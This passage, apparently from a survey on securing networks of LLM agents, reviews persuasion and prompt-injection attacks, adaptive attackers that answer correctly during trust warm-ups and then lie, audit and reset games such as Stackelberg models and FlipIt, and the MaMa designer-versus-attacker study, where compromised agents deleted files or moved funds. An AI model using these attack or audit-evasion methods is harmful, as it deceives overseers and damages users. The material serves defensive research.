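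The team counted how often a benign agent that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one, using questions that the benign agents get right when no attacker is present. The table compares the results for groups of six with the formula's predictions for the invented values $s = 0.1$ and $w = 0.2$.

| Attacker's position | Predicted belief of benign agents | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|
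| Hub of a star | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Any agent in a fully connected group | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Outer agent of a star | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The columns measure different things, so only the order of their values is comparable. Abedini and colleagues prove that the attacker's share of the group's average belief follows this order in any group of three or more whose benign agents are neither fully stubborn nor fully open. An attacker at the hub is the only agent the others hear, so it doesn't have to compete for their trust.

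The rule also tracked the discussions round by round. The team fitted its parameters to the agents' reported beliefs afterwards; the agents never computed the rule themselves. The fitted rule explained 85–98% of the variation in beliefs, depending on the model and task. When the team fitted it only to the rounds up to the seventh, it explained 77–97% of the variation in the last three.

These figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy. The prompts that set each agent's temperament included explicit instructions for changing its mind. A highly agreeable agent was to shift its belief by 70–80% in response to a colleague's reasoning, and a stubborn one was to keep its belief in more than nine rounds out of ten. Some of the regularity the team measured may therefore come from the prompts. Beliefs also often change little from one round to the next, so a forecast of "no change" can look accurate.

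In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) avoid this second problem by scoring predictions of the changes between rounds. They had groups of three agents diagnose diseases from symptoms. On held-out runs, the Friedkin-Johnsen rule explained only 4–12% of the variation in those changes. Under the rule, each belief is a weighted average of the agents' starting beliefs, so it can never exceed the highest of them. Yet with Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above every agent's starting value in 77% of runs. With the other two models, this happened in about a quarter of runs.

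Pokharel and Dantu attribute this to an anchor, a belief from the model's training that keeps influencing the agent regardless of what it said at the start. Adding an anchor raised the explained variation to 44% for Llama but made predictions for gpt-oss-20b much worse.

In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) found a similar pull in networks of 30 agents that debated climate change, vaccines and gun control. An agent's starting opinion never had a weight above 0.04, and including it barely improved the predictions. Adding a pull toward a single opinion, shared by all agents running the same LLM, cut the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%. By contrast, *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) reports that dialogues between agents largely fit the Friedkin-Johnsen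 rule, except with Mistral Large.

The difference matters to a defender because an anchor is harder to set than a prior. The steady state can still be calculated by replacing the prior with the anchor, but it no longer depends on the agents' starting beliefs. Suppose a model's training leaves it undecided about the false claim, with an anchor of 0.5. At $s = 0.1$ and $w = 0.2$, agents that all start at 0 now settle at 0.82 instead of 0.64. A shared anchor protects a group from claims that its model firmly rejects, but leaves every agent exposed on the same topics where the model is unsure. The weights may also vary by topic. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) treats the group's answer as a mix of the agents' initial beliefs, with each agent's share depending on the question.

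### Three levers and what they cost

The formula gives the defender three things to change: the number of benign agents, their stubbornness and their trust in the attacker.

In Abedini and colleagues' tests, going from four agents to eight generally lowered attack success, but the drop was smallest when the attacker was the hub. Adding agents takes more computation and helps only if they draw attention away from the attacker. An attacker who keeps its weight $w$ at 0.2 by arguing more forcefully than everyone else influences each agent as much in a group of a thousand as in a group of six.

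Stubbornness is easy to add through prompts. Raising $s$ from 0.1 to 0.5 at $w = 0.2$ lowers the benign agents' final belief from 0.64 to 0.17. But an agent with $s = 0.5$ that starts out wrong gives half the weight to that mistake in every round, however good the other agents' evidence is, so the group loses much of the benefit of discussion.

Having no stubbornness is risky even without an attacker. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), models slightly distorted beliefs when putting them into words. Among agents with no pull toward their initial stance, these distortions built up into a confident wrong consensus. They mostly did not build up among agents that had such a pull.

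In Abedini and colleagues' tests, making the benign agents more persuasive produced the most consistent gains, plausibly because it reduced the attacker's share of attention and not because it made any agent more stubborn. Prompts did little for Ministral-3-14B, the smallest model, which stayed highly vulnerable in every setting.

### Trust scores and attackers who adapt

Lowering trust in the attacker avoids both drawbacks, but the defender has to find out whom to distrust. Abedini and colleagues give this job to the system's owner, who occasionally inserts questions with known answers. The owner scores the answer each agent gives before discussion and attaches a trust weight to that agent's messages. The other agents are prompted to make these weights their main consideration.

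In the warm-up version, agents answer ten such questions at the start. An agent's trust score is its accuracy squared, so 80% accuracy gives 0.64. The score then stays fixed. Another version skips the warm-up, and the owner updates trust on a random fifth of the real questions. A combined version starts with the warm-up and continues with the updates.

The team's adaptive attacker knows when the warm-up takes place. It answers correctly until the warm-up ends, then starts to lie. The table shows attack success averaged over both tasks and all positions.

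| Model | No defence | Warm-up, ordinary attacker | Warm-up, adaptive attacker | Combined, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.22 |

Against an ordinary attacker, the warm-up cut attack success by about two thirds on average. Against the adaptive attacker, the warm-up was much worse than no defence, because the owner was now telling every agent to believe the attacker. Continued updates undid most of this damage, and Abedini and colleagues conclude that they are an effective countermeasure. However, average attack success under the combined defence was the same as with no defence, and three of the five models did worse than they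 did without trust scores.

A more careful attacker might do better still by answering every question correctly before discussion and then pretending to change its mind. The owner scores only the answer given before discussion, so the attacker would keep its high trust. The adaptive attacker in these tests does not try this. An attacker that changes its answer might be less convincing than an agent that has argued for one answer throughout, but neither the warm-up nor the updates would detect it.

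An attacker can also adapt to the other agents. In *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), three benign GPT-4o agents and one attacker started at random positions on a line from 0 to 20. The benign agents had ten rounds to gather at one point, and the attacker tried to keep them apart. Sun and colleagues used 1,000 recorded discussions to train a model of how stubborn, suggestible and neutral agents respond, and the attacker then learned by trial and error against that model.

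The benign agents reached agreement in 95% of runs without an attacker, 86% with an attacker that simply followed a malicious prompt, and 83% with the trained attacker, or 84% when it had to infer the other agents' personalities from one earlier discussion. With 500 runs per attacker, the three-point gap between the prompted and trained attackers could be due to chance, and the trained attacker did better in only five of the ten mixes of personalities. The trained attacker could choose only a position, which went into a ready-made message, so the result may understate what an attacker that also plans its arguments could do.

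### False claims that agents produce themselves

Agents make mistakes without any attacker, and colleagues may adopt those too. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, models this with

$$H(t+1) = P\,H(t) + \epsilon(t),$$

where $H$ lists the share of false claims in each agent's output, $P$ describes how strongly each agent takes up the others' false claims, and $\epsilon$ stands for new errors. As in an infection model, old errors fade if the largest eigenvalue of $P$ is below 1. New ones keep arriving, however. If each agent's false claims in one round amount to 0.81 of the previous round's level plus a constant amount of new error, the total settles at more than five times that amount.

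Jamshidi tested six agents on 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. Under attack and without a defence, 11.8% of claims were false. A defence that gave less weight to unreliable agents, checked claims with an outside verifier and switched off the worst agents lowered this to 7.2%. Of these three measures, the verifier lowered the rate the most when used alone, to 8.9%. However, corrupting the verifier produced more false claims than planting them through one or two agents.

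The paper's reproduction number has limits as a measure of spread. With the defence on it was 0.81, which should mean that false claims die out, yet their share still grew by 8% between the first round and the last. New errors may explain this growth. The number is also an average over agents, so it can hide a few that spread errors widely. The false-claim rate for runs without an attack is inconsistent too, at 1.8% in one account and 0.6% in another, so small differences in the results deserve little weight.

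### When infection and persuasion models give different advice

The share of false claims in Jamshidi's tests rose from 9.4% with three agents to 15.7% with twelve, whereas Abedini and colleagues found that larger groups resist better. The two models combine influence differently. Abedini and colleagues use the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, in which influence weights sum to 1, so each honest agent added reduces the attacker's influence. In Jamshidi's model, as in an infection model, each new contact is another chance to pick up a false claim.

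Which advice to follow depends on whether one message is enough to compromise an agent. Some planted instructions take over an agent no matter how many honest messages it also receives, so more contacts mean more risk. A false claim has to outweigh what the agent hears from others. A defender could test which case applies by keeping the attacker's message fixed and adding honest ones. If the attack then succeeds less often, the persuasion model is the better guide.

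Limiting contacts, the standard remedy for infection, can backfire against persuasion. If each benign agent hears the attacker and only one other benign agent instead of four, $w$ rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the final belief at $s = 0.1$ from 0.64 to 0.82.

Removing a persuader can be enough to clean up the group, whereas removing the first carrier of a worm does not stop the agents it has already compromised from spreading it. Once the persuader is gone, agents with $s = 0.1$ lose a tenth of their false belief in every round, so it falls from 0.64 to 0.22 after ten rounds. With no stubbornness, they would keep the belief indefinitely, since they would hear only one another repeating it. Resetting the benign agents while the attacker stays in the group would delay the belief's return by only a few rounds.

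Judged by the infection threshold, a star was safer than a fully connected group, but for persuasion the comparison depends on which agent the attacker controls. If the attacker is equally likely to control any of the six agents, Abedini and colleagues' measurements imply an average success rate of about 0.31 in the star, close to the 0.33 in the fully connected group. If the attacker can choose the hub, the success rate in the star is 0.65.

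## Designing the network before the attacker moves

An attacker who can choose which agent to control will pick the one whose loss would do the most damage, so a defender who designs the network in advance has to plan for that choice. Stackelberg security games, the kind of model used in the airport security system ARMOR, model this situation.

Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, give the standard definition. The attacker picks one target from a list, and the defender has a limited number of resources, such as patrols or audits, to cover targets with. Each player has one payoff for an attack on a covered target and another for an attack on an uncovered one, and cover always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. If the defender covers target $i$ with probability $c_i$, an attack there gives the defender an average payoff of

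$$U_d(i) = c_i\,U_d^{c}(i) + (1-c_i)\,U_d^{u}(i),$$

where the superscripts stand for covered and uncovered. The attacker's payoff has the same form. The defender commits to these probabilities, and the attacker responds to them.

### One audit, two agents

Suppose a network has a hub agent and a leaf agent. The defender loses 6 if the attacker compromises the hub and 3 if the attacker compromises the leaf, and the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. The defender can audit one agent on each job. For simplicity, we assume an audit always stops the attack, although a real compromised agent may look healthy.

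If the defender always audits the hub, the attacker attacks the leaf and the defender loses 3. If the defender audits the hub with probability $c$, the defender's expected loss is $6(1-c)$ from an attack on the hub and $3c$ from an attack on the leaf. Both equal 2 when $c = 2/3$, so the attacker has no better target to switch to, as with the random scan in the four-agent company. If mounting an attack reduced the attacker's payoff by more than 2, the attacker would do better not to attack.

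The defender needs to know the attacker's payoffs to work out these odds, while the attacker needs to know only the odds. The defender may not know whether the attacker has studied them, but Korzhyk and colleagues prove that this often doesn't matter. If every resource that can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group, the best odds to commit to are also equilibrium odds in the game where both sides move at once. The proof does not extend to an attacker who can hit several targets. In the example, if an attacker compromises both agents, the defender loses 3 by always auditing the hub and 4 on average under the two-thirds rule.

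### What the attacker can see

Random audits protect a network only while the attacker cannot see which targets have been picked. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) gives the usual reason for assuming the attacker cannot: they watch past patrols to learn the odds, but have to plan the attack before the defender draws that day's patrol. This is plausible for an airport but less obvious for software, where an attacker may be able to probe a system and strike within seconds.

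If the attacker sees which agent the defender is auditing, a defender using the two-thirds rule loses 3 when the audit falls on the hub and 6 when it falls on the leaf, or 4 on average. The defender should go back to always auditing the hub, which reduces the loss to 3. An attacker who knows nothing and assumes that the defender audits each agent half the time will attack the hub, so a defender who always audits the hub loses nothing. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) sorts attackers in much the same way, by whether they learn the exact protection, hold a belief about it or act without any information about it.

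Partial leaks require more care. In *Security Games with Information Leakage*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015) analyze a game with four targets, two of which the defender can protect. The first two targets each give the defender a payoff of 1 if protected and −2 if not, and the other two each give 2 and −1. Without a leak, the defender does best by protecting each of the first two targets with probability two thirds and each of the others with probability one third, for an average payoff of 0.

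Now suppose the attacker can see whether target 1 is protected. If the defender randomizes between protecting the first two targets and protecting the last two, the attacker can tell from target 1 which pair is protected, and the defender's payoff falls to −1.33. Randomizing over all six possible pairs, with each target's odds of protection unchanged, raises the payoff to −0.89. The best plan always protects target 1 and randomizes only the second choice, for a payoff of −0.33, because the attacker then learns nothing by looking at target 1. For a network of agents, this suggests that if outsiders can tell whether a particular agent is being audited, the defender should consider auditing it every time.

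In *MESA*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) tested fixed and random protection on LLM agents. They ranked the channels between agents by how much harm false information could do there. The ranking combines the shape of the communication graph with the accuracy a system loses when they remove a channel or blank out its messages in runs without an attack. In one test, the defender protected two channels and the attacker corrupted three. The table gives the share of tasks whose answers the attack turned from right to wrong, averaged over three sparse networks and two models.

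| Channels the defender protects | Attacker knows the ranking | Attacker also adapts to the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Always the top two | 9.2% | 58.3% |
| Two at random from the top three | 11.4% | 58.1% |
| Two at random from the top four | 12.8% | 47.8% |
| Two at random from all channels | 14.7% | 55.0% |

The adaptive attacker knew exactly which channels the fixed rule protected, but it knew only how the random rules chose channels, not which ones they drew. Compared with the fixed rule, drawing from the top four did 3.6 points worse against the less informed attacker and 10.5 points better against the adaptive one, which still succeeded almost half the time. Li and colleagues chose the pools by hand rather than solving a game for the best odds, so better odds may exist. Their attacker could also corrupt more channels than the defender could guard, which no choice of odds can fix.

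Another option is to hide the network's communication graph. *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (2026) takes this approach, on the grounds that an attacker who reconstructs the graph can identify its critical agents. Even an outsider may be able to reconstruct it by sending queries that make traces of the agents' internal messages appear in the final answer. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker already knows the graph, which is the safer assumption for a design that has to last.

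### How spread sets the stakes

The 6 and the 3 in the example have to come from somewhere. In a network, an agent's value to an attacker includes whatever the attacker can reach from it. Letchford and Vorobeychik (2012), in *Computing Optimal Security Strategies for Interdependent Assets*, add this to a security game by giving each target $t$ the value

$$V_t = w_t + \sum_{t' \neq t} z_{t \to t'}\,w_{t'},$$

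where $w_t$ is the target's own worth and $z_{t \to t'}$ is the probability that a successful attack on $t$ ends up reaching $t'$. They estimate these probabilities by simulating the spread many times from each starting point. After that, the defender can solve an ordinary security game with the new values.

In a star with one hub and five leaves, each node is worth 1 on its own. A compromised hub always compromises every leaf, and a compromised leaf compromises the hub with probability 0.4. The hub's value is therefore $1 + 5 = 6$, and a leaf's value is $1 + 0.4 \times (1+4) = 3$, since the hub would pass the attack on to the other four leaves. These values match the earlier example, but there are now five leaves to protect. The defender does best by auditing the hub with probability 6/11 and each leaf with probability 1/11, for an expected loss of about 2.73. Always auditing the hub gives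 a loss of 3, so randomising helps only slightly, because one audit spread over five leaves gives each of them little protection.

Ignoring spread would be a much bigger mistake. A defender who saw six agents worth 1 each would audit each one time in six, and would lose 5 when the attacker attacked the hub. Letchford and Vorobeychik prove that the loss from this mistake can grow in proportion to the number of targets.

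A defender who can filter what the hub reads from the leaves gains more here by doing so than by any choice of audit probabilities. If a compromised leaf always compromised the hub, every agent would be worth 6 to the attacker, and the defender would lose 5 even with the best audit schedule. If it never did, each leaf would be worth only 1, and the loss would fall to 0.97 with the same single audit.

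Letchford and Vorobeychik assume that protection at a target stops only attacks that enter there, not ones that arrive from a neighbour. They compare this to airlines, which rarely screen bags again when passengers change planes. The assumption may be too pessimistic for LLM agents. If auditing the hub meant scanning everything it reads, including messages from the leaves, always auditing it would hold the loss to 1. But each agent's value would depend on where all the other audits were, which would make the problem much harder to solve for a large network.

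Two of their simulation results bear on agent networks. The defender did about as well in networks dominated by a few hubs, which are usually thought fragile under attack, as in randomly connected ones until protection became expensive, because the best plans guarded the hubs heavily. Errors in the defender's map of the network did more damage. Being wrong about 1% of possible links left the defender much more exposed when each link passed on a failure half the time, but hardly mattered when links did so only a tenth of the time. Designers of agent systems have reason to worry about such errors, because Wu and colleagues found unplanned channels between supposedly separate test runs.

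### MaMa: a designer against an attacker

Audits take the network as given, while *MaMa*, an ICML paper by Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), lets the defender redesign it. One LLM, the Meta-Agent, designs systems of agents, and another, the Meta-Adversary, attacks them.

A system in this game has three parts: the agents, each with its instructions and permitted tools; the tools themselves, which are ordinary functions; and the communication graph. The attacker may rewrite the instructions of a set number of agents, but may not touch the tools or the graph. The designer's problem is

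$$\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,q(a) + \eta\, s(a')\,\big], \qquad a' \in BR(a),$$

where $q(a)$ is the quality of system $a$'s work when nobody attacks it, and $s(a')$ is its safety after the attacker has made the most damaging change allowed. $BR$ stands for best response. The weight $\eta$, which the team set to 1, determines how much quality the designer will give up for safety.

Nobody can compute the best response exactly, because the attacker can write any instructions at all. MaMa searches for it:

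1. The designer proposes a system, and the program runs it without an attack to measure quality.
2. The attacker proposes an agent to take over and new instructions for it. The program runs the altered system and scores its safety.
3. The attacker repeats this 25 times, each time seeing the five strongest attacks so far.
4. The system, its scores and its five strongest attacks go into an archive.
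5. The designer receives an earlier system from the archive, usually a high-scoring one, along with the attacks that worked on it, and makes one small change, such as adding an agent or altering who speaks next.

After 25 rounds, the program returns the system with the best total score. If a compromised planner misleads a booking agent during a run, the harm lowers the score, so the method accounts for spread without a formula for it. The search took between two and five days of computing time for each setting.

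GPT-5.1 was the designer, and the agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B. The attacker was Qwen3-32B, an open model chosen because stronger models tend to refuse the role. Four of the six settings came from the team's earlier benchmark: planning and booking trips, acting as a personal assistant, writing financial articles, and writing code. The other two came from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks.

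The initial systems already used two common defences, restricting each agent to the tools it needs and filtering the tools available for a task. Even so, an attacker who controlled one agent got the personal assistant to transfer very large sums, the financial writers to promise readers a 600% return on a stock, and the coding system to delete all the user's files.

A model judge scored safety and quality from 1 to 5, where 5 is best. The safety figures below are averages of the five worst runs out of 25.

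| Setting | Initial safety, no attack | Initial safety, attacked | MaMa safety, attacked | MaMa quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 | 4.1 |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 | 3.4 |
| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 | 3.8 |
| Code generation | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 | 3.6 |

In financial articles and code generation, the redesigned systems were about as safe under attack as the initial systems were without an attack. Quality held steady in travel planning and rose in the other three settings. The AgentDojo settings also became safer without losing much quality. Nöther and colleagues found that MaMa's systems were safer than those built with two alternative methods. One was a version of the same search that optimised only for quality. The other, Guardian Agents, uses separate agents to watch messages and tool calls and stop the run if they see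 something malicious.

The winning designs often split authority among agents. One requests an action, another drafts it and a third has to approve it, so an attacker who compromises the planner no longer controls the tools. In the star example, this corresponds to lowering the probability that the hub's instructions compromise the other agents. Some designs also told agents to repair damage afterwards, for instance by apologizing when another agent had sent spam. This may improve a judge's rating, but it doesn't prevent the spam from being sent.

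### How far the worst-case claim holds

The paper describes its systems as defending against worst-case attacks, and the game defines safety that way, but the experiments measure something weaker in several respects.

An attacker limited to 25 attempts may miss the best attack, which makes the system look safer than it is. Choosing the highest-scoring design adds to the problem, because a design can score well only because the search missed its weak point. Nöther and colleagues say that longer searches rarely found stronger attacks, but this suggests only that more attempts would not have helped this attacker much. When they compared attackers on travel planning, the average safety score was 2.2 with Gemma3-27B as the attacker, 2.4 with Qwen3-32B and 3.9 with GPT-5-mini, so the measured "worst case" depended heavily on which model was the attacker.

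The best evidence that the designs were not just tuned to Qwen's habits comes from attacking the finished systems again with Gemma, the strongest attacker in that comparison. Safety scores were between 3.86 and 4.26 across the four main settings, although code generation fell from 4.63 to 4.00. The systems also held up when the team replaced the models running the agents with three others, scoring between 3.7 and 4.9 across both attackers, but some of that safety may have come from the new models and not from the design. Both attackers are small models, well behind the best available by late 2026, so a determined attacker today could probably find more weaknesses.

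The main runs also allowed the attacker only one agent. In further tests, most systems stayed safe with up to three compromised agents and then became much less safe, by which point the attacker often controlled more than half the network. Nöther and colleagues also designed systems against two or three compromised agents from the start, and concluded that this makes them safer but lowers their quality. The personal assistant's quality fell from 3.4 to 1.5 when it was designed against three. The gain in safety is unclear, because the safety score rose slightly in travel planning, from 3.8 to 4.0, but fell in code generation, from 4.6 to 4.0. If each design was tested against as many compromised agents as it was built for, these scores would understate the benefit, since designs built for more compromised agents faced a harder test.

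The model judges are also a weak point, because the designer spends 25 rounds learning what they score highly. The team checked the judges against human ratings of 50 runs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the safety judge scored 0.88 and the quality judge 0.80. Agreement was good, but a random sample would contain few of the unusual cases that an optimiser might exploit.

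Tests that don't rely on the judge's opinion are more convincing. In one, the attacker had to make a particular agent take a particular harmful action, and fixed rules determined whether the agent had done so. In another, the attacker controlled no agent and planted instructions in a tool's output, which is closer to how attacks on LLM agents usually begin. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

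| Setting | Targeted action, initial | Targeted action, MaMa | Planted instruction, initial | Planted instruction, MaMa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 56% | 17% | 21% | 1% |
| Personal assistant | 39% | 15% | 46% | 24% |
| Financial articles | 9% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Code generation | 47% | 25% | 10% | 10% |

The improvement holds in most settings and carries over to goals the designer never saw, but it is far from a guarantee. A quarter of targeted attacks on the coding system still worked. Against planted instructions in that system, a simple prompt telling agents to treat marked text as data did slightly better than MaMa, with 8% of attacks succeeding.

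Finally, MaMa adapts during the search but delivers a static defence with no random element. The advantage is that the defence does not depend on keeping a random draw secret, because the search already assumes that the attacker knows the system. Always auditing the hub is similar, since it loses 3 whether or not the attacker is watching. The disadvantage is that an attacker always knows which weakness the design has left open, which is also why random audits were worthwhile. MaMa's archive holds many designs with different weaknesses, and switching between several good ones at random might do better than always using the best, but Nöther and colleagues did not try this.

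The threat model may also lead a designer to guard the wrong places, because it treats every agent as equally easy to take over. In Li and colleagues' tests, corrupting internal channels did the most damage, succeeding around 70% of the time in a ring-shaped network, but an attacker would first need to break into the system. Attacks on channels closer to the outside, such as those from customer-facing agents, succeeded 5–18% of the time. A designer who expects outsiders to attack mostly through web pages and emails might reasonably protect those channels more than they would by following MaMa's objective.

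### A proposal for AI oversight

Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose using Stackelberg security games to decide where people should check AI systems. They report no experiments. They point to the record of such games in physical security, including their use by the US Coast Guard and Federal Air Marshals, and cite savings of more than $100 million for the US government.

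This approach has three suggested uses. A company that trains a model on human ratings could randomise which ratings it rechecks, since earlier work found that poisoning 1–5% of such data can noticeably change a model's behaviour. An organisation testing a model could divide its reviewers among areas such as medicine and coding according to how likely failures are and how much harm they would do. A company running several models could assign the more reliable ones to the tasks where an attack or failure would be worst. The third use is the closest to networks of agents because it includes choosing which team of models handles a task.

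The difficulty in all three is finding the payoffs. An airport has a list of terminals and some idea of how much damage an attack on each would do. There is no such list for the tasks people give an LLM, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that failures may appear late or only when models interact. They also use "attacker" for both people and ordinary failures. The two require different plans, because ordinary failures don't move to wherever reviewers are absent. Letchford and Vorobeychik's model accounts for both by giving the defender a probability that a failure is deliberate. In their simulations, a defender who prepares only for attackers can do much worse when failures turn out to be random.

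An oversight rule that reacts to behavior is not always better than one fixed in advance, even if oversight of deployed models will need to keep learning as risks change, as Kim and colleagues expect. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study an agency that audits people who may lie to obtain benefits in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*. They prove that, under certain conditions, adjusting the odds of an audit after seeing the claims does no better than fixing them beforehand. One condition is that no single claimant can shift the overall pattern of claims. A small network of LLM agents fails that condition, since one compromised hub can change what every other agent reports.

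## Games in which neither side sees everything

An agent can complete its task correctly and still carry out an attacker's instructions. In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 1,187 tool-using tasks while an attacker planted instructions and rewrote them in response to the agent's actions. The attack succeeded in 41% of runs. The agent completed the task in 61% of runs, but it both completed the task and resisted the attack in only 40%. In 21% of runs, the agent completed the task and the attack also succeeded. These runs account for about half of the successful attacks, and a defender who checked only whether the task was done would have missed them.

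The attacker also lacks information, because a defender who resets an agent has no reason to announce it, and the agent then behaves just like one that was never compromised. The audit games in the previous section end after one attack, but when both sides keep moving, each must act on a guess about which agents the attacker currently controls.

### FlipIt: control that changes hands unseen

van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, reduced this problem to one resource, such as a password or a server, and two players with a button each. Pressing the button costs something and gives the player control. Neither player sees the other's presses, and the only way to find out who had control is to press. Player $i$ scores

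$$\beta_i = \gamma_i - k_i\,\alpha_i,$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the share of time in control, $\alpha_i$ the number of moves per hour and $k_i$ the cost of a move, measured in hours of control.

Suppose the resource is an LLM agent, and a reset costs the defender 1 and an attack costs the attacker 2, measured in hours of control. Both move at regular intervals from a random starting time, the defender at rate $\alpha_0$ and the attacker at rate $\alpha_1$. If the defender moves at least as often as the attacker, an attack falls between two given resets with probability $\alpha_1/\alpha_0$, and the attacker then keeps control for half the time between resets on average. The attacker therefore has control for a share $\alpha_1/(2\alpha_0)$ of the time. In the Nash equilibrium, the defender resets every four hours and the attacker attacks every eight. The attacker controls the agent a quarter of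 the time, which equals the cost of the attacks, and the defender's net payoff is $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$.

Regular timing is a good choice as long as neither side learns anything during play. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that it beats every schedule that has the same average rate and whose gaps are drawn independently at random from one distribution.

That changes if the attacker learns, with each move, when the defender last moved. The attacker can then work out the timetable, strike immediately after every reset and hold the agent almost all the time. A defender who resets every four hours gains nothing and scores −0.25, the cost of the resets. Regular resets work against this attacker only if they are less than two hours apart, because an attack then costs more than the control it can win.

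Random timing helps the defender here. If a reset is equally likely in every minute, however long ago the last one was, the attacker can't use the time of the last reset to predict the next. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that the attacker can then do no better than to attack at regular intervals or give up. If resets average one every four hours, the attacker does best by attacking about every 6.7 hours. The attacker then has control 48% of the time, and the defender's score rises from −0.25 to about 0.27.

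The defender can do better by resetting more often. Random resets averaging one every two hours make attacks unprofitable and score 0.5. In the paper's simulations, adding a fixed wait before each random one did better still. With these costs, the best version waited 2.4 hours plus a random time averaging about 1.2 hours. It also drove the attacker out, but with fewer resets, and scored 0.72.

A static defence can therefore hold against an adaptive attacker if what the attacker learns does not help predict the defender's next move. But van Dijk and colleagues considered only defenders whose timing ignores what they find, and conjectured that a defender who used that information could do strictly better. They left open how to design general adaptive strategies. *QFlip* (2019) addressed this question with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error.

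Some attackers can also check the state of the game without attacking. In the password version, an attacker can test whether a stolen password still works by trying to log in, but a defender who changes the password never learns whether anyone had stolen the old one.

*BG-FlipIn* (2025) adds insiders to the game, and *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) describes FlipThem, an extension with several resources in which a takeover requires capturing either all of them or just one. For LLM agents, the game also needs to include attacks that spread and agents that keep working while compromised.

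### The Agentic Network Security Game

Lanier and colleagues include both in the Agentic Network Security Game (ANSG), which they published in September 2026. The game extends a simulator of ordinary computer networks from Lanier and Vorobeychik's *CyGym* (2025).

The ANSG is a partially observable stochastic game. The state of the network changes from step to step, partly by chance and partly because of the players' moves, and each player sees only some signs of that state. Such a game has a set of possible states and, for each player, a set of possible observations, a set of moves and a payoff. It also has a probability for each next state, given the current state and both players' moves, and a discount factor that makes later payoffs count for less. A player's strategy, called a policy, is a rule for choosing the next move based on the player's observations so far. A policy that resets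 agents on a timetable is a static defence, while one that resets them when audits look bad is adaptive.

The network is a communication graph. Each agent has a hidden mode, either benign or malicious, and a number that gives the age of its context. The context is the agent's working history, which a reset erases. A malicious agent can compromise the agents that read its output by including the attacker's instruction in it.

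| Player | Move | Effect | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | Audit | Gives a noisy signal of an agent's mode | Low-value attacks are harder to detect |
| Defender | Reprompt | Intervenes mildly, without a reset | Not specified |
| Defender | Reset | Makes the agent benign | Erases its context |
| Defender | Isolate | Cuts the agent's connections and stops spread | Also cuts off legitimate messages |
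| Attacker | Inject | Tries to make an agent serve the attacker's goal | More valuable goals are easier to detect |
| Attacker | Probe | Helps estimate which agents are still malicious | Gives only an estimate |

To inject a goal, the attacker chooses an agent, the goal's value and one of two channels. Indirect prompt injection adds the attacker's goal to the agent's normal work. The agent still does that work, so the only sign of the attack is a trace that grows clearer with the goal's value. Malicious tool triggering redirects a tool call that the agent was already going to make. This does more damage, but the agent's user doesn't get the result of the call, and the defender is more likely to notice.

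The payoffs are general-sum because the attacker and defender may value the same malicious goal differently. The attacker gains the value of the malicious goals that agents carry out, and the defender loses the value of the work they corrupt.

Lanier and colleagues give no figures for the penalty on each defensive move, but CyGym's settings give an idea of the scale. The defender loses 0.5 for scanning for unusual activity or blocking a connection, and 1 for restoring the whole network from a saved copy. The defender gains 0.3 for cleaning a compromised device and loses 0.01 for cleaning one that wasn't compromised, but cleaning also takes the device out of use for a while. An attacker gains 1 for a successful attack on an ordinary device.

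The ANSG simulator represents each agent as a mode and a few other numbers. The paper does not name any language model that reads prompts or decides whether to obey them. It also does not list the probabilities of injection, detection and spread, so they cannot be checked against rates measured on real agents, such as those for the OpenClaw worm.

### A short play on three agents

This example uses three agents from the customer-complaints company: the web worker, the reviewer that reads the web worker's reports, and the planner that reads the reviewer's reports. All the numbers are invented.

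1. The attacker plants an instruction in a web page by the quieter channel, with a modest goal: add a link to the attacker's site to every report. The web worker becomes malicious but still delivers the product information. The defender sees a finished task and does nothing.
2. The report carries the instruction to the reviewer, which becomes malicious too. The defender, who puts the chance that each of these agents is malicious at 20%, audits both. An audit flags a malicious agent 60% of the time and a benign one 10% of the time. This time it flags the reviewer and misses the web worker.
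3. The defender updates the two estimates separately. The chance that the reviewer is malicious rises to $0.12/(0.12+0.08) = 60\%$, and the chance that the web worker is malicious falls to $0.08/(0.08+0.72) = 10\%$. Suppose that leaving a malicious agent in place costs 4 and a reset costs 1. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 2.4 for the reviewer and 0.4 for the web worker, so the defender resets only the reviewer.
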